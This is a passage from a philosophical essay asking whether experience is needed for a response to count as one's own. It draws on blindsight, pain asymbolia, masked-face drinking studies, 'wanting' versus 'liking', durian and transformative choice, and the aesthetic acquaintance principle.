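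Marcel's later work suggests that Block may have underestimated what blindsight patients can do with their hands. *Blindsight and shape perception* (1998) describes two people who were blind in the right half of the visual field. When they reached for objects there, they adjusted their hands to the objects' shape, size and orientation well above chance. They did less well at identifying which of six letters had appeared, beating chance but not dramatically. Such patients might therefore be able to grasp a glass if asked, but this doesn't show whether they would reach for it unprompted.

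Several philosophers have concluded that blindsight patients wouldn't act on objects in their blind field without prompting, and that this shows what experience does. Owen Flanagan imagined a thirsty patient beside a water fountain who doesn't move towards it unless somebody presses him. He wrote that patients never begin an action towards the blind field because they have no awareness of anything there. Robert Van Gulick drew the more general conclusion that information must normally be part of experience to guide voluntary action. If they are right, blindsight supports premise 5, because the patient has the information and needs water, but apparently can't connect the two without experience.

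Block's objection to arguments of this kind applies here, because the patient lacks access to the information about the glass as well as visual experience of it. The information affects his guesses but doesn't reach the processes he uses to reason and plan, which is enough to explain why he stays where he is. The lack of experience might cause the lack of access, but Block calls that a bold hypothesis.

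He illustrates the hypothesis with a diagram based on a model by the psychologist Daniel Schacter. In this model, specialised processes for shapes, faces and so on send their results to a system for experience, which passes them to an executive system that controls reasoning and deliberate action. Brain damage can cut the route to experience but leave a direct route from the specialised processes to speech or movement, which would explain blindsight patients' correct guesses. Experience has an important function in this model because information must pass through it to guide deliberate action.

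But the diagram could be drawn differently. Perhaps the results go to the executive system first, and experience comes afterwards without affecting anything. Or perhaps experience and the executive system are the same thing. The thirsty patient would stay in his chair in all these cases, so we can't tell from his behaviour which diagram is right.

Removing part of a complex system is a risky way to discover what the part does. Block repeats a story in which Martians vaporise a drinking fountain in the Pentagon to find out what it is for. Water spurts from the pipes and everyone comes out to look, so the Martians wrongly conclude that the fountain's function was to keep people in their offices.

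The example has another weakness as support for premise 5. The patient presumably feels his thirst as strongly as anyone and knows that water would relieve it. He just doesn't know that there is a glass on his right, and if a friend told him, he would probably reach for it, still without seeing it. He lacks visual experience of the glass but still has his feelings about water, so someone who thinks that valence makes a response one's own shouldn't expect him to lose his reason to drink.

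### Seizures and flexibility

Block makes a similar objection to an argument about epilepsy. The neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield described patients who kept walking, driving or playing the piano during a seizure, but only mechanically. The philosopher John Searle accepted Penfield's description of them as unconscious and argued that consciousness makes our behaviour flexible and creative.

Block doubts that these patients lacked experience. One of them made his way through a crowd, and he may well have experienced seeing the people he avoided. Penfield emphasises failures of planning and decision-making and mentions no loss of sensation. If Block is right, the patients kept their experiences but lost much of their ability to respond in their own way. Like the unwilling addict's craving, this would suggest that experience isn't enough to make a response the agent's own, but it wouldn't refute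 premise 5.

### A patient who prompts himself

Block imagines a patient with what he calls *superblindsight* to separate access from experience. Real blindsight patients guess when someone gives them a few options. The superblindsighter has learned to prompt himself, so he might say that he knows there is a horizontal line in his blind field, although he doesn't see it. He just knows this, the way some people know what time it is or which way is north.

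This patient could use the information to reason and act. If he knew in the same way that there was water on his right, he could reach for it when thirsty. If we believe what he says about his experience, his case would show that visual information can guide voluntary action without visual experience. That would refute Van Gulick's conclusion if it covered every possible case, but the word "normally" allows exceptions.

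The superblindsighter wouldn't refute premise 5. Block grants that his thought about the line is conscious in both senses. The earlier state in his visual system that gives rise to the thought is the one that lacks experience. Like the real patient, he can also still feel thirst. A defender of premise 5 could therefore say that the superblindsighter responds to the water through his thirst and his conscious thought, and that the argument doesn't require him to see the glass.

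Some critics deny that superblindsight is access without experience. Bernard Kobes, another commentator on Block's paper, argues that only the thought is directly available for reasoning. The earlier visual state merely causes the thought, so it isn't access-conscious by Block's own definition. *Superblindsight, Inverse Anton, and tweaking A-consciousness further* (2004) also rejects Block's classification, and recommends a stricter definition of access that excludes states with only a weak disposition to affect thought and action. The objection seems reasonable, but whatever we call the earlier state, it would give the thirsty patient a useful belief about the water without his having seen anything.

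Block had found no real superblindsighters when he wrote, and he thought their absence was important. The psychologist Martha Farah had observed that blindsight is always worse than ordinary sight. Block replied that its visual sharpness isn't always worse, since in some circumstances DB detected finer detail in parts of his blind field than in his sighted field. But access always seems to be poor. Block suggested that experience, like the water in his hydraulic computer, might help make information available.

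Anthony Atkinson and Martin Davies, who also commented on the paper, find it natural to think that experience explains access. If someone asks why I can report a pain, the obvious answer is that I feel it. This view predicts that people will have some experiences they can't use, but no access without experience. The absence of superblindsighters fits that. Joseph Levine, another commentator, points out that nobody knows how a felt quality could carry information, though it is easy to see how a liquid could carry it through a machine. The explanation is also circular if being "more aware" of something already means being better able to use it.

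### Patients who disown what they perceive

Humphrey uses DB's refusal to take credit for his guesses as evidence about the sense of self. The refusal also seems relevant to premise 4, because it gives a real example of the contrast behind that premise, between a response that is merely accurate and one that belongs to the person who makes it. DB's answers were correct and depended on the objects in front of him, yet he didn't regard the ability behind them as his own.

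However, premise 4 is about whether a response is someone's own, and people can be mistaken about that. A pianist playing a piece she thought she had forgotten might feel as though her hands were doing it without her, but she would still be the one playing. The philosopher Tyler Burge, whose view *Consciousness and criterion* discusses, would judge DB's ability by its role in his life. Burge holds that a perception belongs to the individual, and not just to some system inside him, if it is connected in the right way to what the whole individual does, above all to how he guides his actions. Burge cites blindsight as an example of perception without consciousness.

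DB's attitude supports premise 5 even less, because he lacked access as well as experience. If the answers had come to him as firm beliefs rather than guesses, he might have regarded them as his own, as people do when they remember a name without knowing how. The contrast with his normal vision may also have made the answers seem less his own.

A recent case lets us examine these possibilities separately. A patient known as TN had two strokes that destroyed his primary visual cortex on both sides, with relatively little damage elsewhere. Beatrice de Gelder, Humphrey and Alan Pegna published their observations of him in 2025. According to *Phenomenal consciousness*, he said he had no visual sensations anywhere, but he could walk through a room full of obstacles, recognise facial expressions, and name the colours of objects. Unlike DB, he was clearly aware of what he perceived, and he commented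 on it unprompted.

TN seems much closer to Block's superblindsighter than any earlier patient. If he describes his experience accurately, a person can notice an object and talk about it spontaneously without any visual experience. Missing access would then be a better explanation than missing experience for why blindsight patients usually don't do this. His case would also suggest that people don't need visual sensations to regard a perception as their own, although commenting on a colour isn't quite the same as saying "I perceived that".

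Humphrey now thinks that Helen may have had this sort of access too. Besides pausing in front of obstacles, she once stared at a peanut just beyond her reach, prepared to stretch out her arm, and then held back. He also cites research by Takashi Isa and colleagues, who found that monkeys with blindsight can use working memory and learn new associations. These animals act on what they perceive without being told to guess, so they pose a problem for Flanagan's argument unless they have some visual experience.

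### Whether blindsight is really unconscious

Phillips argues that blindsight in human patients is conscious vision, but so weak and so different from ordinary sight that the patients don't acknowledge it. His argument uses *signal detection theory*, which separates how well someone can detect something from how willing they are to say that it is there.

Suppose a patient has to say whether a light has flashed. His visual system produces a signal of varying strength even when there is no flash. Let the signal average 0 without a flash and 1.5 with one, with a standard deviation of 1 either way. He says "yes" only if the signal is above a certain level, which psychologists call his *criterion*. If he is very cautious and sets it at 3, he will report only about 7 per cent of the flashes, and an examiner will probably conclude that he is almost blind.

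Now suppose that the flash comes in one of two intervals and he has to say which. He can simply choose the interval with the stronger signal, so his criterion no longer matters. The theory predicts that the proportion he gets right will be

Φ(d′ / √2)

Here d′ is the distance between the two averages, 1.5 standard deviations, and Φ is the proportion of a normal distribution below a given value. The result is about 86 per cent. A patient can therefore deny nearly every flash and yet "guess" very well from the same weak signal, as GY did with the black disc.

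This example explains how someone can guess well while honestly denying that they see anything, but it doesn't show that they feel the signal, since a light meter with a high threshold would produce the same results. Phillips therefore also relies on what patients say about their experiences and on a range of predictions about their behaviour. He accepts that he must explain why patients are so much more cautious about the blind field than the sighted one, and why their criterion is unstable for stationary objects.

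Other evidence suggests that some patients experience something. Block wrote in 1995 that GY, who sometimes knew that a stimulus was present while claiming to see nothing, seemed to have some kind of sensation. The review *Visual experience and blindsight* found many remarks about remaining visual experience, which often contradict one another. *Seeing without seeing*, a summary by the lighting company Innerscene, describes a study of one patient, GR, who showed the usual pattern of blindsight in two experiments. A third experiment used a new method for reporting experience, and its results suggested that her vision was conscious but severely degraded. A choice between "seen" and "not seen" may therefore be too crude for such experiences.

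Michel and Lau replied to Phillips in *Is Blindsight Possible Under Signal Detection Theory?* (2021). They accept that his view explains some of the studies, and that some patients keep a little awareness of some stimuli. But they argue that in other cases patients' awareness is clearly worse than their ability to detect things would suggest. They add that a change in someone's criterion may sometimes change what she perceives, not only what she is prepared to say. They think blindsight is important because of this gap between ability and awareness, which can exist even if awareness isn't completely absent.

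If they are right, researchers might be able to improve on the example of the thirsty patient by comparing two conditions in which a person detects objects equally well but is more aware of them in one. They could then see whether she reaches for the objects without prompting more often when she is more aware of them. She would probably also have better access to the information in that condition, so Block's objection would still need an answer.

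The argument from the thirsty patient also fails if Phillips is right. The patient would then have some visual experience of the glass and still not reach for it, so a total lack of visual experience couldn't explain the failure to reach. Block noticed this in 1995, when he warned that patients might have experiences they didn't report. But Phillips's view could help a defender of premise 5. If TN has faint visual experiences that he doesn't recognise as sight, his spontaneous comments aren't evidence that anyone can make such comments without visual experience.

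## Pain that does not bother, and liking that is not felt

People with *pain asymbolia*, a rare effect of brain damage, say that they feel pain and can tell where it is, but they don't mind it and do little to protect themselves. If we take them at their word, they have a felt quality without the response that normally goes with it. This is almost the opposite of blindsight, in which patients respond to things they say they can't see.

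Asymbolia can't refute premise 5 by itself, because the premise is that only experience supplies what an object is to a subject, not that every experience does. But the condition may show which part of an experience moves people to act, or that an experience moves them only if something else is already in place. A counterexample would have to be a response without the feeling. Some psychologists think they have found one in thirsty students who drank more or less of a soft drink without reporting any change in how they felt.

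### The patients

Berthier, Starkstein and Leiguarda (1988), in *Asymbolia for pain*, describe six patients who seemed unconcerned about their condition and unable to learn to escape from harm or protect themselves. Five also failed to react to verbal threats. Four patients had damage on the left side of the brain and two on the right. The extent of the damage varied, but it always included the insula, a region folded deep inside each hemisphere. Berthier and colleagues suggest that the damage disconnects the areas that register sensations from the limbic system, which is involved in emotion.

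There are few other reports, and some are confusing. Nikola Grahek, who introduced asymbolia to other philosophers in his book *Feeling Pain and Being in Pain* (2007), cited only six papers on it. *Pain Asymbolia Is Probably Still Pain* (Duval and Klein, 2025) quotes the earliest report, by Schilder and Stengel in 1928. They pricked a woman's left hand and asked if it had hurt. She said it did hurt, but she didn't know what it was. Then she clutched her chest and wondered whether the pain was in her heart. In a 1948 report, two patients repeatedly said that a pinprick didn't hurt, even when it drew blood. Some patients also had aphasia, which makes it hard to understand or produce speech, so it isn't clear what their answers meant.

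Griffith and Kind argued in 2024 that these patients' reports of pain are too rare and ambiguous to establish that they feel it. Duval and Klein agree that the reports are rare and ambiguous but think the patients probably do feel pain. Some patients without aphasia call their experience pain, and nearly all the patients acknowledged pain in at least some tests. People whose pain has changed so much might well hesitate over what to call it. Perhaps the few who never reported any pain couldn't feel it and were misdiagnosed.

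Griffith and Kind also object that if pain necessarily includes an unpleasant part, an experience without that part can't be pain. Duval and Klein reply that pain may be more like a biological species, whose members can lack a typical feature. Humans typically have kidneys, but a person on dialysis who has none is still human. The argument about response doesn't depend on which side is right about the word "pain", as long as the patients feel something when the pin goes in.

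### Grahek's reading: a sensation without its unpleasantness

Grahek thought that ordinary pain combines a sensation, such as sharpness in the left thumb, with an unpleasantness that pushes the person to do something about it. He argued that in asymbolia the sensation remains but the unpleasantness is gone, so the patient has a sensory quality without valence.

Something similar seems to happen to people on morphine, who often say for a while that their pain is still there but no longer troubles them. Duval and Klein caution that this evidence comes from people who are "very, very high on morphine". *The value of consciousness* adds the example of patients who have had a cingulotomy, an operation on the front part of the brain that surgeons sometimes use to treat chronic pain. They too can say where they are injured but report that they no longer care.

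Grahek also wanted evidence of the reverse, unpleasantness without the sensation of pain. Together, the two kinds of case would form what neuropsychologists call a *double dissociation*, which they treat as evidence that two abilities depend on partly separate brain processes. But he had only one such patient, from a 1999 report, and many readers think this patient had a pain that was hard to locate.

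If Grahek is right, a sensory quality isn't enough to produce a response. A patient with pain asymbolia feels the pin but doesn't move her hand, so she is a real case like the imaginary person who sees anger as a red mist. This is another reason to define "experience" in premise 5 so that it includes valence.

*The value of consciousness* also uses asymbolia to support its claim that the unpleasantness of pain makes people care about avoiding harm. The patients' failure to learn protective responses fits that claim well. But Block's objection to arguments from brain damage applies here too, since the patients may also have lost processes that evaluate injury whether or not those processes are felt.

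### Klein's reading: patients who no longer care about their bodies

Grahek's view that asymbolic patients feel pain without its unpleasantness doesn't explain why five of Berthier's patients ignored verbal threats, since a threat doesn't cause pain. Clinicians have also reported asymbolic patients who were indifferent to loud noises and oncoming trucks.

In *What pain asymbolia really shows*, Klein concludes that patients with asymbolia have lost a general capacity to care about their bodily integrity, and that their indifference to pain is only one result. Someone driving an old car to the scrapyard may likewise notice a working oil warning light and ignore it because she no longer cares about the car. Klein thinks asymbolia reveals how a person's relationship to her pains can break down, not what pain itself is made of.

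Duval and Klein trace the two readings to different nineteenth-century clinical traditions. German clinicians looked for a specific failure to grasp the meaning of pain signals, while French clinicians treated indifference to pain as one symptom in a larger cluster. The French approach connects asymbolia with *depersonalisation*, a sense of detachment from oneself or one's body, which by some estimates as many as 70 per cent of people experience at least once. This connection means that the evidence for Klein's reading isn't limited to a handful of patients, though briefly feeling unreal is much milder than ignoring a danger such as a truck.

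His reading raises the question of whether the pain is still unpleasant. The Philosophers' Magazine's *When Pain Isn’t Painful* argues that if it were unpleasant, the patients would pull away from pinches and pricks, as people who have had a lobotomy do, and would call it unpleasant. A masochist may put up with unpleasant pain for the sake of something else, but it's hard to see what an asymbolic patient would gain from it. The article then considers whether the patients might have stopped caring about unpleasantness itself.

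Some philosophers combine the two readings and say that the patients' pain is no longer unpleasant because they have stopped caring about their bodies. That seems the most promising view, since it explains why the patients stay calm both when pricked and when threatened. It assumes that pain and bodily care are closely connected. The philosopher Frédérique de Vignemont has offered counterexamples, but Klein, in *Pain, care, and the body*, replies that they are weak and that the evidence is consistent with the connection.

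If caring about one's body has to come first, premise 5 faces a more serious problem than it does on Grahek's reading. The pin would be something to avoid because the patient cared about her hand, and the pain would mainly be a sign that the hand was in danger. Adding valence to "experience" wouldn't solve this, because the valence would itself depend on the caring. A defender could answer that caring is partly a feeling, perhaps the ordinary sense that this body and its pains are one's own, which seems to fade in depersonalisation. But if caring is a pattern of priorities that can continue without any feeling, as it seems to in a father who is fast asleep, then at least part of what the pin is to her comes from something other than experience.

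### Faces too brief to notice

The drink experiments come from *Unconscious Affective Reactions to Masked Happy Versus Angry Faces Influence Consumption Behavior* (Winkielman, Berridge and Wilbarger, 2005). In the first experiment, 39 students rated their thirst and then sorted neutral faces into male and female. Before each neutral face, another face appeared for 16 milliseconds, too briefly for most people to notice. These hidden faces were all neutral in the first eight trials. In the next series, they were all happy, all neutral or all angry, depending on the student's group.

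After each series, the students received a pitcher containing 600 ml of a lemon-lime drink and could pour and drink as much as they liked. They also rated how pleasant they felt on a scale from −5 to 5, either just before or just after drinking. These are the estimates for a very thirsty student, one standard deviation above the average:

| Hidden faces | Poured | Drunk | Mood |
|---|---|---|---|
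| Angry | 37 ml | 12 ml | 2.34 |
| Neutral | 58 ml | 29 ml | 2.02 |
| Happy | 79 ml | 46 ml | 1.70 |

The differences in pouring and drinking were statistically significant. Mood changed slightly in the opposite direction from the one expected, but no more than chance would explain. The faces had no reliable effect on students who weren't thirsty. The researchers later flashed more hidden faces, showed the students two clearly visible faces after each one, and asked which had been hidden. The students chose correctly 51.6 per cent of the time, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

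In the second experiment, 29 students took one sip of the drink and rated it. Thirsty students who rated it immediately would have paid 38 cents for a can after happy faces and 10 cents after angry ones. Thirsty students also wanted about half a cup more of the drink after happy faces and a sip or two more after angry ones. This time the researchers asked about 20 aspects of mood, such as feeling excited or irritable, and again found no reliable change. The faces also did not affect how delicious or sweet the students thought the drink was.

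These are large effects from a slight cause, and the samples were small. The effects were also fragile. In both experiments, a later series of faces with the opposite expression made no difference, perhaps because the students had got used to the faces. Students who filled in the mood questionnaire before rating the drink offered the same price whichever faces they had seen.

### Attempts to repeat the result

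Winkielman's own laboratory reported a partly similar result in *Influence of Suboptimally and Optimally Presented Affective Pictures and Words on Consumption-Related Behavior* (Winkielman and Gogolushko, 2018). In the first experiment, 50 students drank more after happy faces than after angry ones, and the effect was again strongest in thirsty students. But the effect on pouring was too small to be statistically significant, and thirst didn't change it. Words with pleasant meanings, which the researchers expected to have a weaker effect, seemed if anything to make thirsty students drink less.

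A second experiment with 48 students replaced the hidden faces with visible pictures or words. Students drank more after pleasant pictures than after unpleasant ones, but their thirst no longer mattered. Neither experiment found a significant change in mood, though a mistake destroyed the more detailed mood ratings from the first. Winkielman and Gogolushko call their conclusion about mood very tentative and say it needs much larger samples. No independent laboratory seems to have published a direct replication of the original drink study.

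There are also doubts about the older research that inspired it. In 1993, Murphy and Zajonc reported that people liked unfamiliar Chinese characters more after a hidden smile and less after a hidden frown. Replication Index's *Unconscious Emotions* (2021) points out that only 16 people saw the hidden faces in the main study, and that all four comparisons with the control conditions were barely significant, which would take a good deal of luck. The blogger suspects selective reporting. His own similar experiments, with pictures of beautiful beaches and dirty toilets, didn't work, and he couldn't completely hide smiling faces on a computer screen.

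Lähteenmäki, Hyönä and colleagues (2015), in *Affective Processing Requires Awareness*, argue that earlier experiments hadn't strictly controlled what people noticed. They conclude from five experiments with 178 participants that people have to be aware of a picture for it to affect them emotionally.

That conclusion is about seeing the face, but premise 5 is about feeling the reaction to it. Even if nobody can react to a face without seeing it, someone could see a smile, want a drink more because of it, and feel no different. In the 2018 experiment, faces shown for 200 milliseconds, long enough to see, affected drinking about as much as faces shown for 10 milliseconds, and neither reliably changed anyone's mood.

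### "Liking" and "wanting"

Berridge, who worked on the 2005 study, has a theory that would explain such a reaction. He and the neuroscientist Terry Robinson divide reward into several processes, including "wanting" and "liking". "Wanting" makes a thing attractive, so that an animal approaches it or works to get it. "Liking" is the reaction to the thing itself, such as the way rats, monkeys and human babies lick their lips at something sweet. The quotation marks distinguish these processes, which can occur without a feeling, from the conscious wanting and liking that people usually mean by the words.

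*“Wanting,” “Liking,” and Their Relation to Consciousness* (Anselme and Robinson, 2015) reviews the evidence that wanting and liking are separate processes. Rats that have lost most of their dopamine neurons don't approach sweet food and will starve without help, yet they lick their lips normally when someone puts it in their mouths. Mice with a genetic defect that stops them making dopamine behave in much the same way. Conversely, mutant mice with unusually high dopamine levels seem more eager than normal mice to reach sugar at the end of a runway, but their faces show no more enjoyment when they eat it. People addicted to drugs often say they crave the drug intensely although it gives them no more pleasure than before, and sometimes less.

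This is good evidence that "wanting" and "liking" can occur separately, but it doesn't show that either is unfelt. It was also unclear whether either was unfelt in the rats that approached the salt lever.

The human evidence is more direct. In a 1992 experiment that Anselme and Robinson describe, recovering cocaine addicts could press one button for an injection of cocaine and another for salt water. When the dose was only 4 mg, they reported feeling no more than they did with salt water, and their heart and circulation did not respond. They still chose the cocaine more often, though they believed they had tried both about equally.

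*What is an unconscious emotion* (Berridge and Winkielman, 2003) presented the effect of hidden faces on drinking as evidence of unconscious "liking". The 2005 results look more like "wanting", because the faces changed how much more of the drink students wanted and what they would pay for it, but not how delicious they said it was.

Anselme and Robinson acknowledge that nobody has yet demonstrated a double dissociation between these unconscious processes and their conscious counterparts. The cocaine experiment may provide half of one, since the addicts' choices changed without a reported change in feeling. The other half would require showing that a person's conscious desire can change while the underlying "wanting" stays the same.

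### Whether an unfelt nudge is a response to the drink

A feeling can be too weak to report. The students might have ignored a faint change in how they felt, much as Phillips thinks blindsight patients deny faint visual experiences. Winkielman and colleagues accept that they may have missed a change in mood, but they argue that a reaction strong enough to double the amount someone pours can't have been very weak. However, even a slight feeling can decide whether someone pours a little or a lot.

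The experiments may also have measured the wrong feeling. A person who finds a drink a little more tempting doesn't necessarily feel more cheerful, excited or proud. The thirsty students in the second experiment said they wanted more of the drink after happy faces, so they were aware of some change in their attitude to it, though not of its cause. If they felt that wanting, the experiment shows that a conscious desire can have an unnoticed cause, which a defender of premise 5 can easily accept.

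Even if none of the students felt anything, their behaviour is a poor example of forming their own response to an object. Thirsty people already want to drink, and the faces only changed how much they drank. A stranger's expression caused that change, rather than anything about the drink. The extra 40 ml or so therefore doesn't meet the requirement in premise 4.

The result counts against the view that people choose only by how things feel to them. That view is stronger than the claim that valence guides animals roughly towards what is good for them. If the effect is real, some of the evaluation that determines how much a person drinks can change without her reporting any feeling.

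The addicts come closer to a counterexample, because their preference for one button depended on what the injection did to them. But they had all used cocaine before, presumably with strong feelings, so a trace of the drug may have revived an old attraction. They also didn't know they had a preference, so they could hardly have weighed it or decided against it. A more convincing case would be someone who had never tried a substance before, felt nothing when she took it, and still came to knowingly choose it over the alternatives because of what it did for her.

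| Finding | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Pain asymbolia, on Grahek's reading | A sensory quality without valence isn't enough for a response | Whether the valence has to be felt |
| Pain asymbolia, on Klein's reading | Pain moves only someone who cares about her body | Whether that caring is a feeling |
| Hidden faces and the drink | Thirsty people may drink more or less without reporting a change in mood | Whether the effect is reliable, and whether an unfelt process could produce a new response |
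| Rats and mice with altered dopamine | "Wanting" and "liking" are partly separate | Whether the animals feel either one |
| Low doses of cocaine | People can prefer a drug whose effects they don't report feeling | Whether they needed to have felt its effects before |

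## Judging food and art for oneself

The recovering addicts who preferred a dose of cocaine they couldn't feel had all taken the drug before, so past experiences may have guided them. Someone choosing a food for the first time has no such experience to draw on. L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) describes a choice between pineapple and durian at breakfast in Thailand. Suppose the traveller knows and likes pineapple but has never eaten durian, a fruit with a notoriously strong smell. What she hears about it doesn't help much, because some people find it repulsive, others call it the king of fruits, and one chef said its taste could only be described as "indescribable".

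Paul argues that the traveller can't choose by which taste she prefers, because she doesn't know what durian tastes like. She can't say how much she would value tasting it, so she can't compare it with the pineapple. She could instead order the durian out of curiosity or toss a coin, which Paul thinks is fine when only breakfast is at stake.

The traveller is in much the same position as the woman who read a chemical description of a fruit, though Paul's conclusion is about rational choice. Paul compares the traveller to Mary before she sees red, but sets aside the dispute over whether experience teaches new facts. *Transformative Experiences and the Equivocation Objection* reconstructs the argument from two premises. The first is that people can know what an experience is like only by having it. The second is that they can estimate, even roughly, what it is worth to them only if they know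 what it is like. The best-known replies largely accept the first premise and attack the second.

### Putting a value on durian

According to decision theory, people should multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, add up the results for each option, and choose the option with the highest total. Suppose the traveller rates foods on a scale where 0 means she would be just as happy eating nothing. She gives pineapple 6 and still needs a number for durian.

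Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, suggest that she can get one from other people. In their simplified example, half of those who have eaten durian quite like it, and the other half find it slightly nauseating. Say that these reactions are worth 8 and −2 on her scale. If she has no reason to think that she resembles one half more than the other, the expected value of durian is

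0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × (−2) = 3

and she should have the pineapple. But she may know something about herself. Perhaps she loves blue cheese and other pungent foods, and 90 per cent of people with the same tastes like durian. Then the expected value is

0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × (−2) = 7

and she should try the durian. She breaks even if 80 per cent of people like her enjoy it.

She has done all this without knowing what durian tastes like. Pettigrew explains in *Transformative experience and decision theory* that she doesn't need to know, because the possible values are only numbers and she can list them without imagining any flavour. "I would give durian an 8" is then an ordinary hypothesis about the world, and she can collect evidence for it as she would for one about the weather.

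Dougherty and colleagues add that people can know what an experience would be worth to them without knowing what it is like. Those who have never been tortured know they would hate it. Behaviour can also be evidence. Anyone can see that a dog racing around a beach is enjoying itself, though nobody knows what it is like to be a dog. And a new food usually resembles some familiar ones, so a person who can't stand soy sauce, anchovies or parmesan has good reason to expect to hate Vegemite, the salty Australian spread.

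According to Dougherty and colleagues, Paul has agreed that it can be rational to rely on what others say in simple cases like the fifty-fifty durian, but she thinks the difficulty remains where people's reactions vary widely. Dougherty and colleagues answer that mixed evidence makes any decision hard, whether or not it involves a new experience. This seems right, since a family deciding whether to move back to a town may hear contradictory reports about what it is like now, and they have the same difficulty even though they know what living there is like.

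### A response or a forecast

Even if the traveller can get a number for durian, a choice based on it may not be her own response. Paul has a similar worry, because she thinks people want to make important choices "in a way that is true to ourselves", from their own point of view. If the traveller relies only on data about other people, she might seem to let them choose for her, like someone who obeys a moral code without sharing its values.

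Pettigrew replies that she is using other people as evidence about herself. If she learned that everyone in the survey disagreed with her about every other food, she would stop trusting the survey, whereas someone who simply went along with the majority would not. The same test applies to the diner who ordered rabbit because a critic praised it in a guidebook. If she would still order it after learning that the critic hates all her favourite dishes, she is deferring to him; otherwise, she is using him to find out about her own taste.

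This is a good defence of the traveller's choice. She is trying to satisfy her own preferences and can revise her decision, so in those senses the choice is hers. But the 7 isn't her response to durian, because when she takes a bite she will rate it either 8 or −2. The 7 also depends on the survey, so another thousand replies could lower it to 5 overnight even though she still hadn't tried durian. Once she has eaten some, she won't learn from new replies whether she liked it.

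So the 7 is a forecast, and premise 4 requires a response that comes from what the object is to the subject. One could still say that the forecast is about what durian is to her. If durian's appeal is its tendency to please people of a certain kind, and she is one of them, then durian is already delicious to her in this sense before she has tried it. Her order comes from what the fruit is to her, which she inferred from good evidence. Someone who accepts this can't say that a response to an object always requires experience of that object.

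Paul is more interested in choices that change what people want. A woman might be happy without children and not want any, even though all the evidence suggests that if she had a child, she would much prefer parenthood to her present life. If she trusts the evidence, she has to act against her current preferences. Paul thinks being rational could then alienate her from herself.

Pettigrew proposes that a woman deciding whether to have a child give some weight to the values she has now and some to those she would have later. Suppose she values her life without a child at 6, now and in the future. She currently values parenthood at 2, but as a parent she would value it at 9. If she weights her present and future values equally, parenthood comes to 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 9 = 5.5, so she should stay as she is. If she gives her future values a weight of 0.6, parenthood comes to 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 9 = 6.2,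 so she should have the child. She may learn from a survey of parents that she would reach 9, but she can't learn from it which weights to use. Pettigrew doesn't settle this either, but he points out that if she gives little weight to any values unlike her present ones, she may just be prejudiced in favour of how she already is.

In *Becoming a Vampire*, the first chapter of her book *Transformative Experience* (2014), Paul advises deciding such cases by asking whether we want to discover who we will become. That may be sensible, but the woman would then be responding to the prospect of discovery, and she could want to make that discovery without having any view about what parenthood is like.

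### Kant's dinner guest and the acquaintance principle

In his *Critique of the Power of Judgement* (1790), Immanuel Kant describes someone whose host lists the ingredients of a dish, reminds him that he likes each one, and rightly praises the food as healthy. The guest ignores these reasons, tastes the dish himself, and judges it by that.

Kant thought that judgements of beauty work in the same way, since they rest on the judge's own pleasure and nobody can prove to him that something is beautiful. But he also distinguished art from food. Someone who enjoys a wine should admit that it is pleasant *to him*, and he has no quarrel with a friend who dislikes it, whereas someone who calls a painting beautiful expects everyone to agree. It's hard to see how anyone could demand that agreement when his judgement rests on his own feeling.

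The British philosopher Richard Wollheim gave the idea its modern name, the *acquaintance principle*, in the 1980 edition of *Art and Its Objects*. The principle, which Robert Hopkins quotes, is that judgements of aesthetic value must rest on first-hand experience of their objects and can't pass from one person to another "except within very narrow limits". Someone who has read twenty glowing reviews of a film can report that critics admire it, but on this principle she can't yet judge that it's good.

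This resembles premise 5, but it is a rule about how people ought to form certain judgements. A rule against something usually implies that people can do it. If nobody could think a film was good without seeing it, there would be little point in telling them not to.

### Objections to the principle

Malcolm Budd, writing in 2003, doubted that any sound argument supports the principle. Under the principle, nobody can find out that a painting is graceful by working it out from an accurate description of the shapes and colours, or by hearing it from a reliable judge. Even if nobody could work it out from a description, a reliable judge might still be able to tell us. If a friend with good taste has seen the painting and knows that it is graceful, she can presumably pass this on, as she could tell us that the gallery closes at six. But Budd thought that she can't pass on the appreciation of the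 painting.

Livingston (2003), in *On an apparent truism in aesthetics*, considers whether a description or a substitute could take the place of a work of art. Most people who have an opinion about the *Mona Lisa* formed it from photographs, and hardly anyone who admires Glenn Gould's piano playing heard him in person. Livingston ends by arguing that even a perfect description can't give us our own sense of how worthwhile it is to experience the work, and that it sometimes spoils the experience, as a detailed summary of a thriller does.

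Conceptual art is another problem for the acquaintance principle. In 1917 Marcel Duchamp submitted a urinal to an exhibition under the title *Fountain*. Some philosophers think that anyone who hears this can judge whether it was witty, and that looking at the urinal would add very little. Sauchelli, in *In Defence of the Acquaintance Principle in Aesthetics*, argues that such works don't refute a suitably qualified version of the principle. *The Acquaintance Principle* suggests instead that the principle is more plausible in some domains than in others. It seems much more plausible for the taste of soup than for the cleverness of a joke.

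Nguyen (2020) reports in *Autonomy and Aesthetic Engagement* that Jon Robson has proposed that the rule concerns what people may assert, not what they may believe. It sounds odd to say "It's a wonderful film, but I haven't seen it," perhaps only because "It's a wonderful film" suggests that the speaker has seen it. Nobody finds it odd when someone buys a ticket because the reviews have convinced her that the film is wonderful.

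These objections suggest that one person can pass on to another a belief about how good a soup or a sonata is, but not the enjoyment of it. None of them implies that a person could appreciate either one from a report.

### Why people want to work it out themselves

If reliable critics can tell us which paintings are good, we need another explanation of why it seems wrong to adopt their opinions. Most people take the pills their doctor prescribes without understanding the chemistry, but far fewer would be content to take their opinion of a jazz recording from an expert.

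Nguyen separates two demands that earlier writers often treated as one. The acquaintance principle requires us to experience the work, and a principle of autonomy requires us to reach our judgement by our own efforts. For each demand, he gives an example of someone who meets it without meeting the other.

In Nguyen's example, Brandon never visits a museum without an audio guide. He looks at the paintings it recommends, finds each detail it mentions, and accepts its opinion only when he can see for himself what it describes. But he never looks for anything else or forms a view of his own. Kate watches many films and thinks hard about them. She has seen so many from certain studios that she also judges films she hasn't watched, and calls *Justice League* boring and ponderous because the same company's other superhero films were. Nguyen would trust Brandon's opinion of a Van Gogh and dismiss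 Kate's opinion of *Justice League*, but he thinks Kate has a much richer life with art.

Nguyen argues that appreciating art is like playing a game. A marathon runner tries to reach the finish line, but she would gain nothing by taking a taxi there, because she adopted the goal for the sake of the running. Similarly, he argues, people try to judge a work correctly because trying makes them look closely, notice what they missed, and revise their interpretations. He calls this process *engagement* and thinks its value explains the rule against borrowing opinions, since someone who looks up the verdict skips the engagement.

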